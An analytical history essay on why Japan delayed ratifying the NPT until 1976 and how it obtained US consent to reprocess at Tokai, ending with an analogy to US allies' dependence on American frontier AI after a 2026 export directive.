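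They also had to explain why other countries could not claim the same permission. They described Tokai as "an already completed pilot plant built by an NPT party". Japan would use the plutonium only in an existing research programme, and the plant would contribute to the international study. The United States could limit its finding to a certain amount of fuel and so avoid saying that safeguards could work at reprocessing plants in general.

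This is good evidence that ratification helped Japan, but it was only one of several reasons. The paper said more about the political damage a refusal would cause and about the plant's experimental purpose.

### The September 1977 settlement

Smith negotiated the final terms in Tokyo from 29 August to 1 September with Sosuke Uno, the head of Japan's Science and Technology Agency. The hardest question was what would happen after two years. The Americans wanted Japan to convert Tokai to coprocessing unless both governments agreed that the method was ineffective, which would have let Washington insist on the change by withholding its agreement. Japan was willing to convert the plant only if both agreed that the method was effective, which would have let Tokyo prevent the change.

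On the second day, Japan made a useful concession by offering to postpone a plant for turning plutonium solution into solid plutonium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. It had already paid a West German company $5 million towards the equipment. Smith thought the offer showed that Japan took coprocessing seriously, since the planned equipment could not have handled a mixture of plutonium and uranium. Carter accepted the Japanese wording only hours before the last session.

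The two governments signed the joint determination in Washington on 12 September. For the next two years, Japan agreed to:

- reprocess no more than 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel at Tokai
- postpone the plutonium conversion plant
- take no major steps towards a second reprocessing plant
- postpone any decision to use plutonium commercially in ordinary reactors.

It also promised to study coprocessing and to help the IAEA improve safeguards. The plant began operating on 22 September.

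Ninety-nine tonnes was less than a quarter of what Tokai had been designed to process in two years, but Japan could test the plant as its engineers had planned and produce some plutonium for research. Japan gave up less than the terms suggest, because commercial use of plutonium was still years away. Carter could tell other countries that even Japan, which badly wanted plutonium, had agreed to wait.

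Takeda (2010), in *Changing Japan–U.S. Relationship in the 1970s and Nuclear Power Development*, argues that Japan obtained an exception to Carter's policy because it cooperated by supporting the policy's general aims, while Western European governments frustrated the policy by refusing to take part. I find this persuasive, though the Europeans could refuse partly because their agreement gave the United States no veto, whereas Japan needed American consent and had to offer something in return.

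### From 99 tonnes to long-term consent

The settlement soon needed extending because the international study ran longer than expected. The study ended in February 1980 without endorsing Carter's view that reprocessing was more dangerous than the alternatives. Japan kept reprocessing under short extensions. It had reprocessed about 79 tonnes by November 1980, and the State Department expected it to reach the limit early in 1981. The two governments raised the limit by 50 tonnes that February, but only for a few months.

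Congress had meanwhile passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required the president to seek stricter terms in existing nuclear agreements. Japan also needed American approval for each shipment of American-origin spent fuel to Britain or France. Mansfield called these repeated requests for permission "rather embarrassing". Smith proposed approving such activities for several years at a time, but some of Carter's other advisers objected, and Carter lost the 1980 election before the government adopted the idea.

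President Ronald Reagan was more willing to let close allies reprocess. In October 1981 the United States allowed Tokai to process up to its full design capacity of 210 tonnes a year while the governments worked out a permanent arrangement. The new *Joint Determination for Reprocessing of Special Nuclear Material of United States Origin* (1981), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, referred to Japan's "continued adherence" to the NPT.

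In June 1982 Reagan decided to offer Japan and Western Europe long-term approval. Mansfield, still ambassador, had called the American restrictions a thorn in Japan's side that Washington should remove completely. Senator John Glenn opposed making "an exception for Japan", according to the National Security Archive.

A permanent agreement took almost five more years. Japan wanted advance consent without reopening the 1968 agreement, which still had two decades to run. The United States insisted on a new agreement that met the requirements of the 1978 act. Japan gave way in 1985, and the two governments settled the main terms in January 1987. Japan's trade ministry called the result "blanket consent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (1987).

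The new agreement took effect in July 1988. Under it, the United States consented in advance to reprocessing at listed plants, plutonium storage and shipments of spent fuel to Britain and France. Japan could add new plants by notifying the United States, if their safeguards met agreed standards. In exchange, Japan accepted new American controls, including a veto on enriching American-supplied uranium to 20 per cent or more. The controls also covered plutonium made in American-supplied reactors, even if the fuel came from elsewhere.

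The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Reagan that it opposed the agreement, partly because the consent covered future plants whose safeguards were still under study. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger reportedly objected to giving long-term consent without limits on the quantity or use of the plutonium.

Under the 1988 agreement, the United States can suspend its consent to Japanese reprocessing to prevent a serious increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. The agreement gives Japanese withdrawal from the NPT as one example of what could justify suspension. It allows suspension only in the most extreme circumstances, and only by a decision at the highest level of government. The agreement therefore made NPT membership important to keeping that consent, twelve years after Japan had joined.

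### Japan's plutonium programme since 1988

The agreement gave Japan much more freedom to reprocess, but Japan has struggled to use the plutonium. Monju, a prototype breeder reactor meant to lead to commercial ones, operated for only 250 days in more than twenty years, and the government decided in 2016 to close it. By 2017 Japan owned about 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, about 11 of them in Japan, and had no clear use for most of it. In July 2018 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission announced that it would reduce the stock.

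The second reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho, was designed to separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. In 2017 its owner planned to open it in 2018, but missed that date. In August 2024 the company postponed completion again, to fiscal year 2026.

The 1988 agreement had an initial term of thirty years, and since July 2018 either government has been able to end it on six months' notice. Japan therefore still depends on continued American agreement, though it no longer has to ask about every shipment. Yamamura and colleagues estimated in 2014 that more than 70 per cent of Japan's enriched uranium and of its plutonium was subject to American control.

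### What was NPT membership worth?

One reading is that treaty membership failed to protect Japan. Japan had accepted comprehensive safeguards and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, yet its main supplier, the United States, raised a new objection within months. West Germany had made the same promise but kept its freedom to reprocess American-origin fuel because of Euratom's agreement with the United States. The two parties did not settle a replacement for that agreement until 1995.

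The other reading is that Japan got an exception because it was both an NPT member and an American ally. American officials mentioned the NPT when distinguishing Tokai from possible plants in countries such as Brazil, Pakistan and India, none of which had joined the treaty. Carter's government continued to oppose reprocessing in Brazil and Argentina while allowing it in Japan. The dispute might well have been harder to settle if some Japanese politicians had still been publicly arguing for keeping a nuclear option.

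I think the second reading explains the outcome better, but treaty membership and an American alliance were not enough on their own. South Korea had both, and it too had ratified after India's test. In 2018 its agreements with Washington still did not allow it to reprocess, and it was asking why Japan could. Japan also had an almost completed plant, a large nuclear industry and the ability to help or embarrass an American president whose policy had few supporters abroad.

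Japan might have obtained better terms on reprocessing if it had made a more precise request before ratifying. It demanded treatment comparable to Euratom's on inspections and got that principle into a written draft, but on reprocessing its 1970 statement contained only a general objection to restrictions. It could have asked Washington for the same freedom Euratom had to reprocess American-origin fuel, or at least for a written test of when safeguards were effective.

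Washington might have refused, particularly after India's nuclear test. Even a written standard would not have been fully secure, since Congress later ordered the president to renegotiate existing agreements. But Euratom's experience suggests that a clear contractual right would have put Japan in a stronger position. Washington would have had to ask for a change, and Japan could have started the Tokai plant while the two governments argued.

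## Did benefits or dependence on the United States decide it?

Neither benefits nor dependence on the United States explains the decision alone. The wait for equal inspections accounts for most of the delay up to 1975. After India's nuclear test, Japan's reliance on American fuel made staying outside the treaty look riskier, but the records historians have used so far do not show that the United States forced Japan to ratify. Quarrels in the LDP explain much of the delay in the final year.

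### How each explanation could fail

Japan had asked for equal inspections, secure fuel and a restated defence pledge. If these benefits decided the matter, Japan should have ratified soon after getting them, whatever the United States wanted. The explanation fails if Japan ratified without them or kept waiting after it had them.

Japan relied on the United States for enriched uranium and defence. If this dependence decided when Japan ratified the treaty, Japan should have ratified when Washington wanted it to, and sooner if Washington threatened to withhold either. This explanation fails if Japan ignored clear American requests, or moved towards ratification while Washington was indifferent.

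| Period | What Japan had obtained | What Washington wanted | What Japan did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1971 | The IAEA's model agreement, from 1971 | No pressure on other countries | Waited |
| 1972–October 1973 | The same | Diplomats favoured ratification; Nixon and Kissinger privately advised Japan to take its time | Began talks with the IAEA; refused to promise ratification in public |
| November 1973–May 1974 | Agreement in principle on treatment like Euratom's | Little interest at the top | Made no move to ratify |
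| June 1974–January 1975 | The same | Decided to seek Japan's ratification, but did not formally ask | Reconsidered in June; officials argued for early ratification in January |
| February–July 1975 | A draft safeguards agreement, settled during 1975, and a renewed defence pledge | Formally asked for ratification | Submitted the treaty; the Diet did not finish with it |
| August 1975–June 1976 | The same, with the pledge now public | Kept asking, and hinted at easier exports | Ratified |

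Benefits and dependence on the United States explain Japan's delay equally well until November 1973, because Japan lacked the terms it wanted and the American president was not asking it to ratify. Japan's refusal to promise ratification in the 1973 joint statement is only weak evidence against dependence, because Kissinger had privately advised Sato against ratifying.

The next fifteen months are a better test, because Japan had an agreement in principle with the IAEA and Washington had not yet formally asked for anything. If benefits decided the matter, the government should have pressed ahead. For most of that time it did little, and by January 1975 it had not even resumed the talks. A defender of the benefits explanation could reply that the agreement in principle had not yet delivered the benefit, and that Japan first had to build its own inspection system. That is fair, but it makes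 the explanation harder to refute, since one can nearly always find some benefit that has not yet arrived.

Still, Foreign Ministry officials were recommending early ratification by January 1975, the month before the American request, so the request cannot have created their support. In their paper, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, they wrote that equality in peaceful uses of nuclear energy was the point Japan had "been most emphasizing" and that it was now in prospect, four and a half years after signature.

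Both benefits and dependence on the United States give reason to expect ratification from February 1975, but neither explains why it took another fifteen months. The strict benefits explanation has the further problem that Japan ratified on only the prospect of benefits, with its safeguards agreement unsigned, no guarantee of fuel and no promise on reprocessing.

Dates alone cannot settle the dispute, because too much changed at once. India's test in May 1974 altered both American policy and the Japanese debate, so a Japanese reaction to India can look like a reaction to American policy. Miki replaced Tanaka as prime minister less than three months before the American request. Japan and the IAEA settled the safeguards draft in 1975, the year of that request, and West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty that May. Fighting within the LDP then slowed ratification for reasons that had little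 to do with fuel or inspections. Separating these causes requires evidence of what people thought would happen if Japan stayed out of the treaty.

### The case for American leverage

O'Mahoney provides the most detailed evidence of this kind. In *The Smiling Buddha effect*, he argues that India's nuclear test made the United States and Canada care more about the treaty, and that they used nuclear supply to get other countries to ratify it. He calls this leverage "a crucial element" in the decisions, without claiming it was the only one, and accepts that Japan was also negotiating over inspections.

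The evidence that policy changed is strong. Kissinger ordered his review five days after India's nuclear explosion. A. E. Ritchie, the senior official in Canada's foreign ministry, met Kissinger on 18 June 1974 and described the problem as protecting the treaty: "Not India, but the others."

There is also good evidence that the Americans meant to use nuclear supply to influence Japan's decision. In July 1974 the State Department and the arms control agency proposed telling Japan that it would "be in a more favorable position" for nuclear cooperation if it joined the treaty. Officials discussed making some deliveries or technical cooperation "contingent on membership". They had heard that Japanese supporters of the treaty wanted such an incentive, for example access to enrichment or reprocessing plants that non-members could not get, because they needed an argument to use at home. Some of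 the pressure on Japan was therefore a response to a Japanese request.

The last step in O'Mahoney's argument, that American hints influenced Japanese votes, is the weakest. He shows that Japanese companies and officials worried about supply, but most of his Japanese testimony comes from American cables, and it doesn't show that this worry changed anyone's position. He acknowledges the main alternative, that Japan would have ratified when it did without any American diplomacy. The Foreign Ministry's early support makes that alternative hard to rule out.

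Part of the American effort also involved no leverage. When the United States corrected the impression left at San Clemente, the treaty's opponents lost an argument, but Japan's fuel supply was no less secure than before.

There is better evidence that the United States had indirect leverage. The ministry's remarks on Egypt and Israel show that American export policy toward other countries was affecting Japanese reasoning before Ingersoll made his request.

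### The case against it

Dane Swango, who studied the American records of the treaty's negotiation, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2014. In a passage that O'Mahoney quotes, he writes that the United States "was not willing to use" fuel supplies to coerce states into joining. He also found no shared understanding among the negotiators that nuclear assistance was offered in exchange for giving up weapons.

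The *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum on "The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime"* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviewed Swango's article with others on the period. One of the reviewers, Jane Vaynman, argues that American help with nuclear power gave countries no reason to join the treaty, because the United States was already providing it before the treaty and could still give it to countries that stayed out. She adds that access to technology appealed mainly to countries that had none, while the countries that worried Washington were the advanced ones. Japan fits this argument only in part, since it had the reactors and the engineers but could not enrich its own fuel.

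Swango and O'Mahoney disagree less than they seem to, because Swango's article covers the treaty's design in the 1960s and O'Mahoney's covers the two years after India's test. The United States could have refused to tie fuel to membership in 1968 and begun hinting at a connection in 1974. A 1971 contract clause had already given Washington the legal means to make that connection, though it had not used them on Japan. Swango's finding is still evidence against the claim that Japan signed in 1970 in a clear trade of fuel for renouncing nuclear weapons.

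According to Miller (2015), Swango thinks the superpowers negotiated the treaty mainly to stop West Germany and India from getting the bomb. That also fits the mild treatment of Japan. Andrew Coe and Vaynman argue instead that the superpowers became willing to bear the burden of enforcing the treaty when they learned that allies with nuclear weapons depended less on their protection. If so, we would expect the United States to have pressed an ally as capable as Japan from the start, but under Nixon it did not.

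James Cameron and Or Rabinowitz (2016), in *Eight Lost Years?*, attribute the limits of American policy to Nixon's doubts about the treaty, the spread of power away from the United States and the continuing priority of containing the Soviet Union. According to O'Mahoney, they conclude from Kissinger's advice to Ford against "heavy pressure" in Tokyo that Washington played no important part in Japan's ratification. He objects that they miss what happened around Ford's visit, including the repeated assurances that followed.

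One briefing paper from November 1974 cannot describe the following eighteen months, but the later record also supports the view that Washington pushed, though gently. Ingersoll made a request in February 1975 and attached no penalty to it.

If the United States put little pressure on Japan, Japan may have held out until it got its terms. The best evidence for this comes from West Germany and the Netherlands, which had also waited for a satisfactory safeguards agreement. They got one through Euratom in April 1973, and both parliaments approved ratification before India's test, while the White House was still avoiding pressure on anyone. O'Mahoney notes that neither country was a target of the later American campaign. An industrial ally could therefore decide to ratify once it was satisfied with the inspections, though West Germany also wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc. Japan got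 its draft agreement two years after the Europeans and ratified about a year after them, roughly as one would expect if the inspection terms had determined the timing.

This explanation fits events after the spring of 1975 less well. By then Japan had the draft safeguards agreement and Miyazawa had brought back the US defence pledge, yet the Diet did not approve the treaty in that session. Japan also ratified before all its demands were met, while still complaining about disarmament.

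Anti-nuclear feeling helps to explain why Japan built no bomb, but it was strong throughout 1970–1976, so it cannot explain why Japan ratified the treaty in 1976 rather than 1971. Some people who opposed nuclear weapons also disliked the treaty because it let five countries keep theirs.

The wish to keep a weapons option explains part of the resistance in the LDP. Ratification preserved some of that option because the treaty allowed enrichment, reprocessing and withdrawal. That made the treaty easier to accept, but the text had allowed all three since 1968.

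### Italy and South Korea

Italy is the clearest case of supply pressure. As a member of Euratom it had good inspection terms from April 1973, but unlike West Germany it did not then move towards ratification, which suggests that the terms were not enough. India's nuclear test set off a long argument in the Italian parliament and press, and senior diplomats tried to delay ratification. One of them, Roberto Ducci, said in May 1974 that he knew of no sign from the United States that delay would affect fuel deliveries.

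O'Mahoney shows that American officials tried to change that belief. Italy also wanted American export credits for a large expansion of nuclear power. In January 1975 Iklé warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might damage cooperation on fuel and credits if Italy did not ratify. The diplomat complained that the Italians were "having their feet put to the fire by everyone". When the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March, he promised to consider supplying uranium only after Italy had ratified.

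Italy then asked for a waiver of the clause that tied Euratom's safeguards agreement to NPT membership, which would have let it meet its suppliers' conditions without joining the treaty. Its partners refused, and the Italian Senate approved ratification on 23 April 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained to his ambassador in Tokyo that the countries selling Italy uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

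Historians have found no comparable statement by Miki. Japan was also a less urgent target than Italy. When Kissinger asked in August 1974 whether the plan was to get countries that had already signed to ratify, Iklé answered, "Primarily Italy".

South Korea's case shows that the timing of events can mislead. On 7 March 1975 a US senator introduced a resolution to delay an American loan for a South Korean reactor until Congress had reviewed it. South Korea's National Assembly approved the NPT twelve days later, and many scholars concluded that American pressure had worked. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) still attributes the approval to Washington's use of technical cooperation as leverage.

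Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, used Korean and Canadian archives to reconstruct the decision:

- In December 1974 the Canadian cabinet made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a CANDU, a heavy-water power reactor.
- On 20 January 1975 Canada's ambassador told the Korean foreign minister that Canada would reconsider the sale if Seoul refused.
- On 23 January Korean ministers and officials agreed to recommend ratification. The prime minister approved this in February.
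- On 24 January the State Department told the Canadians that it had not made ratification a condition of any of its own dealings with South Korea.
- On 4 March Kissinger told the American embassy in Seoul to press for ratification.
- On 7 March President Park Chung Hee gave his approval, on the day the senator introduced the resolution.

South Korea had nearly decided to ratify before American pressure began. Jang concludes that it ratified to get Canadian reactors, which it also wanted as a source of plutonium for a secret weapons programme. That programme continued until December 1976, so the government had not given up the bomb when it ratified under pressure. According to *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*, research on the programme has focused on the alliance between Seoul and Washington, which may be why Canada's part went unnoticed for so long.

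Canada's condition on South Korea concerned a named reactor. An official delivered it in person, and ministers met to discuss it three days later. This makes supply pressure on Japan more plausible, because the same two suppliers were using it elsewhere in the same months, but O'Mahoney has no evidence for Japan as direct or firm as this.

### When an offer is also a threat

Benefits and dependence are hard to separate as explanations because the United States controlled two of the three main benefits. If Washington promised better supply to members, it could have been rewarding Japan for joining or threatening to punish it for staying out.

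The answer depends on the fuel supply Japan could have expected if nobody had linked fuel to the treaty. An offer would have improved that supply if Japan joined and made it no worse if Japan refused. A threat would have made it worse if Japan refused.

In an invented example, Japan expects to buy 100 tonnes of enriched uranium from the United States each year. Washington makes an offer if it promises treaty members 110 tonnes and keeps selling 100 to everyone else. It makes a threat if it sells members 100 tonnes and cuts everyone else to 90. Joining is worth ten tonnes in both cases, so a planner in Tokyo has the same reason to recommend it. But refusing the offer leaves Japan with the 100 tonnes it expected, while defying the threat leaves it with ten fewer.

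Scarcity can turn one into the other. Suppose that the United States can enrich only 200 tonnes a year and has two customers, Japan and West Germany, which each want 110. Without any link to the treaty, each gets 100. Washington now promises to fill the orders of NPT members first:

| Who has joined | West Germany gets | Japan gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| West Germany only | 110 | 90 |
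| Both | 100 | 100 |

In this example, once West Germany has joined, Japan can get back to 100 only by joining too. The offer made to the first country therefore works as a threat to the last, even though nobody has mentioned a penalty. The United States did not ration fuel in this way, as far as the records show, but Japanese planners expected American capacity to reach its limit around 1980, and most of Japan's industrial competitors had joined by May 1975.

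The baseline also depended on what Japan wanted to buy. Japan already had contracts for reactor fuel, so any suggestion that deliveries might stop was a threat. It had never been able to count on getting foreign enrichment technology, so a better chance of getting some was an offer.

New fuel contracts were harder to classify as a benefit or as pressure, because the terms for countries outside the treaty were changing. In 1973 such a country could expect to buy American fuel on ordinary terms, but by early 1976 the suppliers were tightening their rules for non-members. When Kissinger said in September 1975 that ratification would simplify exports, an American could call this an offer to spare Japan some new difficulties, while a Japanese buyer could answer that the suppliers had created those difficulties themselves.

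A threat also has to be believable. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, argues that if Washington wants a country to think its whole relationship with the United States is at stake, Washington may have to take risks. Canada risked losing a large sale in South Korea, whereas the United States took no such risk with Japan and kept delivering fuel.

The inspection terms were therefore a benefit separate from dependence on the United States, because Japan got them from the IAEA and could have wanted them just as much if it had bought its fuel elsewhere. For fuel, benefit and dependence are largely inseparable, since ratification was valuable mainly because Japan depended on a supplier that might treat non-members worse. For defence, they are only partly separable. Japan wanted the pledge because it depended on American protection, but there is no sign that Washington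 threatened to withdraw that protection if Japan stayed out of the treaty.

On present evidence, inspections were the most important cause of the delay. Japan said so in advance, its officials repeated it in private, and European countries that made the same demand behaved similarly. Worry about fuel probably helped the government win over conservatives in 1975 and 1976. American wishes by themselves explain the least, because Japan took more than a year to do what Washington had formally asked.

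### If Japan had stayed out until 1980

If the Diet had rejected the treaty in May 1976 and Japan had stayed out for four more years, fuel would probably have kept arriving at first. The first problem would have been reprocessing. Carter was determined to stop the spread of nuclear weapons when he took office, according to a first-person account in The Strategist's *Is nuclear proliferation back?*. His officials could not have cited Japan's NPT membership to justify an exception for the Tokai plant. Japan might still have got permission because it was an important ally, but probably later and on worse terms.

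If Japan had stayed out of the treaty, its next problem would have been fuel. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required buyers of American nuclear exports to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. This rule took full effect in 1980, though the president could waive it. Japan could have accepted such inspections without joining the treaty. But the promise of treatment no less favourable than Euratom's was part of Japan's NPT safeguards agreement, so Japan would have had to negotiate equal treatment again, with less to offer in return.

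If Japan had not ratified in 1976, it might well have given in and joined by 1980. Its ratification would then have looked much more like Italy's, with a specific American law and a date after which supply was in doubt. Japan ratified two years before that law existed, which is evidence against coercion, but only modest evidence, because Japanese companies could already see which way the rules were moving.

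### Which archives could settle it?

Most of the evidence for American leverage comes from American files. O'Mahoney relies heavily on State Department cables, the papers of Winston Lord and the Ford Library. These are good sources on what Washington intended but weaker on what changed minds in Tokyo. Jang's work on South Korea shows how much a country's own records can change the account of its decisions.

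For Japan, four sets of papers would help most:

- **The Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Archives**, the source of the January 1975 paper, may hold briefings for the cabinet from the following sixteen months. They could show whether Ingersoll's request changed the government's timetable.
- **LDP records and Miki's own papers** could identify the members who changed sides, and their reasons.
- **Files of the trade ministry and the power companies** should include correspondence with the American enrichment authorities. A letter that made a particular delivery wait for ratification would be the best evidence of coercion.
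- **Canadian cabinet records**, which Jang used for South Korea, could show whether the link with uranium that Kyodo reported in April 1976 was a formal condition.

When the doubters in the LDP changed their minds matters most. If they did so in 1975, after the defence pledge and the safeguards draft, the alarm over supply in early 1976 came too late to persuade them. O'Mahoney's case would be much stronger if they changed their minds only after that alarm.

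## What does the case suggest for US allies that want frontier AI?

Japan's experience suggests that an ally should get the terms of supply in writing while it still has something to withhold. Japan set a precise condition on inspections and got most of what it asked for. It made only a general objection on reprocessing and had to bargain over the details after ratifying. US allies now rely on the United States for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2026, the US government cut allies off from two of these models almost overnight.

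No binding treaty limits frontier AI, so this section argues by analogy, and the analogy fails in several places. Comparisons with Japan are inferences from the history above unless a source is named.

### What the allies buy and what they build

An AI model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training the model on specialised chips. Most customers never hold the weights and use the model over the internet while it runs in a data centre. An ally can therefore depend on the United States for the model, the cloud service that runs it, or the chips. A supplier can cut off a customer's access to a model or cloud service within hours. Chips keep working after delivery, so an export ban on them matters most to a country that wants more computing capacity.

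Japan depends on American suppliers for all three and is spending public money to change that. Its largest project is Noetra, a company that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda set up to develop a Japanese model for robots and factories. In June 2026 the industry ministry promised Noetra 387.3 billion yen, about $2.4 billion (Jiji Press, *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*). The grant comes from a programme that will provide 1 trillion yen over five years (Jiji Press, *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*). Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, told Asia Times that a production line controlled by an AI could stop if a change in foreign law restricted the AI's use.

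The project will still run on American technology. Noetra plans a data centre with about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and expects to open it in June 2028. The market research firm IDC discusses this arrangement under the heading "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence" in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026). Japan wants to own the factory data and finished models, while Nvidia provides the most advanced computing. Similarly, Japan's Tokai plant needed American consent to process American fuel.

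Japan's AI law, Act No. 53 of 2025, promotes AI research and use and requires the government to adopt a basic plan. The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026, two weeks after Washington lifted its restrictions on the two models. In *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office wrote that Japan "must avoid excessive dependence on any particular country or company". It called its goal "AI Sovereignty" and divided it into autonomy and indispensability. Autonomy means Japan can choose its AI and keep it running through a disruption, above all in government, defence and critical infrastructure. Indispensability means other countries need what Japan makes.

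The government is starting with its own offices. About 180,000 officials use an AI system called GENAI, and Japan's Digital Agency is testing models from five Japanese companies in it. The trial uses SAKURA Cloud, the only domestically developed service approved for the Government Cloud.

By "indispensability", the plan means leverage. Japanese companies supply machines and materials that chip factories need, including the chemical dichlorosilane. China has restricted imports of dichlorosilane from Japan, according to Japan Today's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, so customers can use trade to apply pressure too. If Japan withheld materials to pressure Washington, it would hurt its own exporters and might delay the chips that Noetra needs.

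The other three allies have different strengths:

- **South Korea:** Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. South Korean companies also train their own models, largely on Nvidia chips.
- **Britain:** Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's AI Security Institute has experience of testing frontier models, which would be valuable in any inspection system.
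- **France:** Mistral, a Paris company, develops general-purpose models and has published the weights of many of them. It too relies on Nvidia chips.

No US ally can match American spending. Brookings, an American think tank, expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Japan's 1 trillion yen, about $6 billion, is spread over five years. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no other country is close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. That is probably right about any ally acting alone. But American companies' AI chips contain Korean memory and are made in factories that use Japanese materials, so the allies would have more influence if they acted together.

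Japan's strongest bargaining tool in the 1970s was withholding ratification, which worked because other governments wanted it to join the treaty. US allies today have no AI treaty to ratify, so the nearest equivalent is their cooperation on export controls. Since 2023, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, as Washington wanted. They could ask for assured access to American AI as a condition of continuing or tightening those controls.

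### The chip rule and the June directive

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on AI exports that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland, faced limits on how many they could buy. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were largely barred from buying them. The rule also added model weights to the list of controlled exports, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

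Just Security reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which it thought "would have stifled American innovation". This removed the quantity limits on countries like Poland, but also the written preference for Japan and other close partners, although they had done nothing to lose it. An American regulation is a weak basis for a long-term plan because the next administration can cancel it without consulting anyone abroad.

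The 2026 case began in April, when the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic at first let only about 50 organisations use it. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). A few days later it released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and gave Fable 5 stronger safeguards against misuse.

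On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. The government argued that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and that the model was too dangerous, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

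Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the restrictions were lifted in stages. On 26 June Anthropic announced that it could supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted companies and agencies, all American. Four days later the department lifted the directive, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Anthropic was still arranging with the government to give international partners access to Mythos.

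The legal basis for the directive was uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export regulations "a strained fit" for a case like this, and notes that the January 2025 rule would have created the category covering model weights. Japan's fuel contracts of the 1970s also let Washington end supply, but they specified the ground, a conflict with American duties under the NPT. In June 2026, an ally could not have predicted the cut-off from a contract or a published rule.

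Buying from several American companies gives an ally only partial protection, because the same government regulates all of them. OpenAI, another leading developer, initially released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. In August the administration completed an officially voluntary framework for frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the emerging system "de facto licensing".

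### What the allies lost

The immediate losses were small. In May, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, agreed on Japanese access to Mythos with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The access took a little over three weeks to arrange, according to the 3 June transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (Financial Services Agency of Japan, 2026). Japanese officials were still setting up a testing environment when the directive came, ten days after Anthropic's announcement. Katayama said on 16 June that suspending this work would not necessarily be a major issue.

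Katayama was more concerned that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been available worldwide for three days, which might have increased the danger of cyberattacks. Japan therefore wanted both access to the models and protection from other people's use of them, much as it had wanted both nuclear technology and limits on nuclear weapons. Four days after the directive, Japan had not received a precise official explanation from Washington. Katayama added that if the United States was going to control what it disclosed, it would be enough for Japan to be "treated on a most-favored basis". The remark, in the agency's transcript of 16 June 2026, was about information rather than access to the models, but it rests on the same principle as the equality clause in Japan's safeguards agreement.

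Japanese organisations soon found other suppliers. By 25 June, the country's three largest banks had become eligible to use an advanced AI tool from Google (Jiji Press, *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool*, 2026). That week, the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a product that coordinates several existing models to match Fable 5 on benchmarks (Constantin, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, 2026). However, Google is also American, and Sakana's product depends on continued access to other companies' models.

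In Britain, the Labour MP Al Carns wrote that "a foreign government" had switched off the model while researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Those projects cannot have made much progress if they used Fable 5, which had been public for only about three days. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of getting an offer that had taken weeks to negotiate.

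Other governments treated the episode mainly as a warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that having only one option was never a good idea. French President Emmanuel Macron promoted a joint effort with India, and France cited the case when it announced plans to replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. Gartner, a technology research firm quoted by Axios, expected more such interventions.

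Washington also began to discuss wider access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the June directive, led meetings on this during the G7 summit that month, according to Axios. The governments considered a scheme for "trusted partners", which Chatham House warns would increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access. The talks still gave allies an opening to ask for written terms, and the Americans had just shown why allies needed them.

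### Three proposals

Several proposals borrow from the NPT or would give middle powers a larger role, and they offer an ally like Japan very different bargains.

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains an annotated draft treaty. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips. Article I, whose statement of purpose follows Article I of the NPT, bars members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

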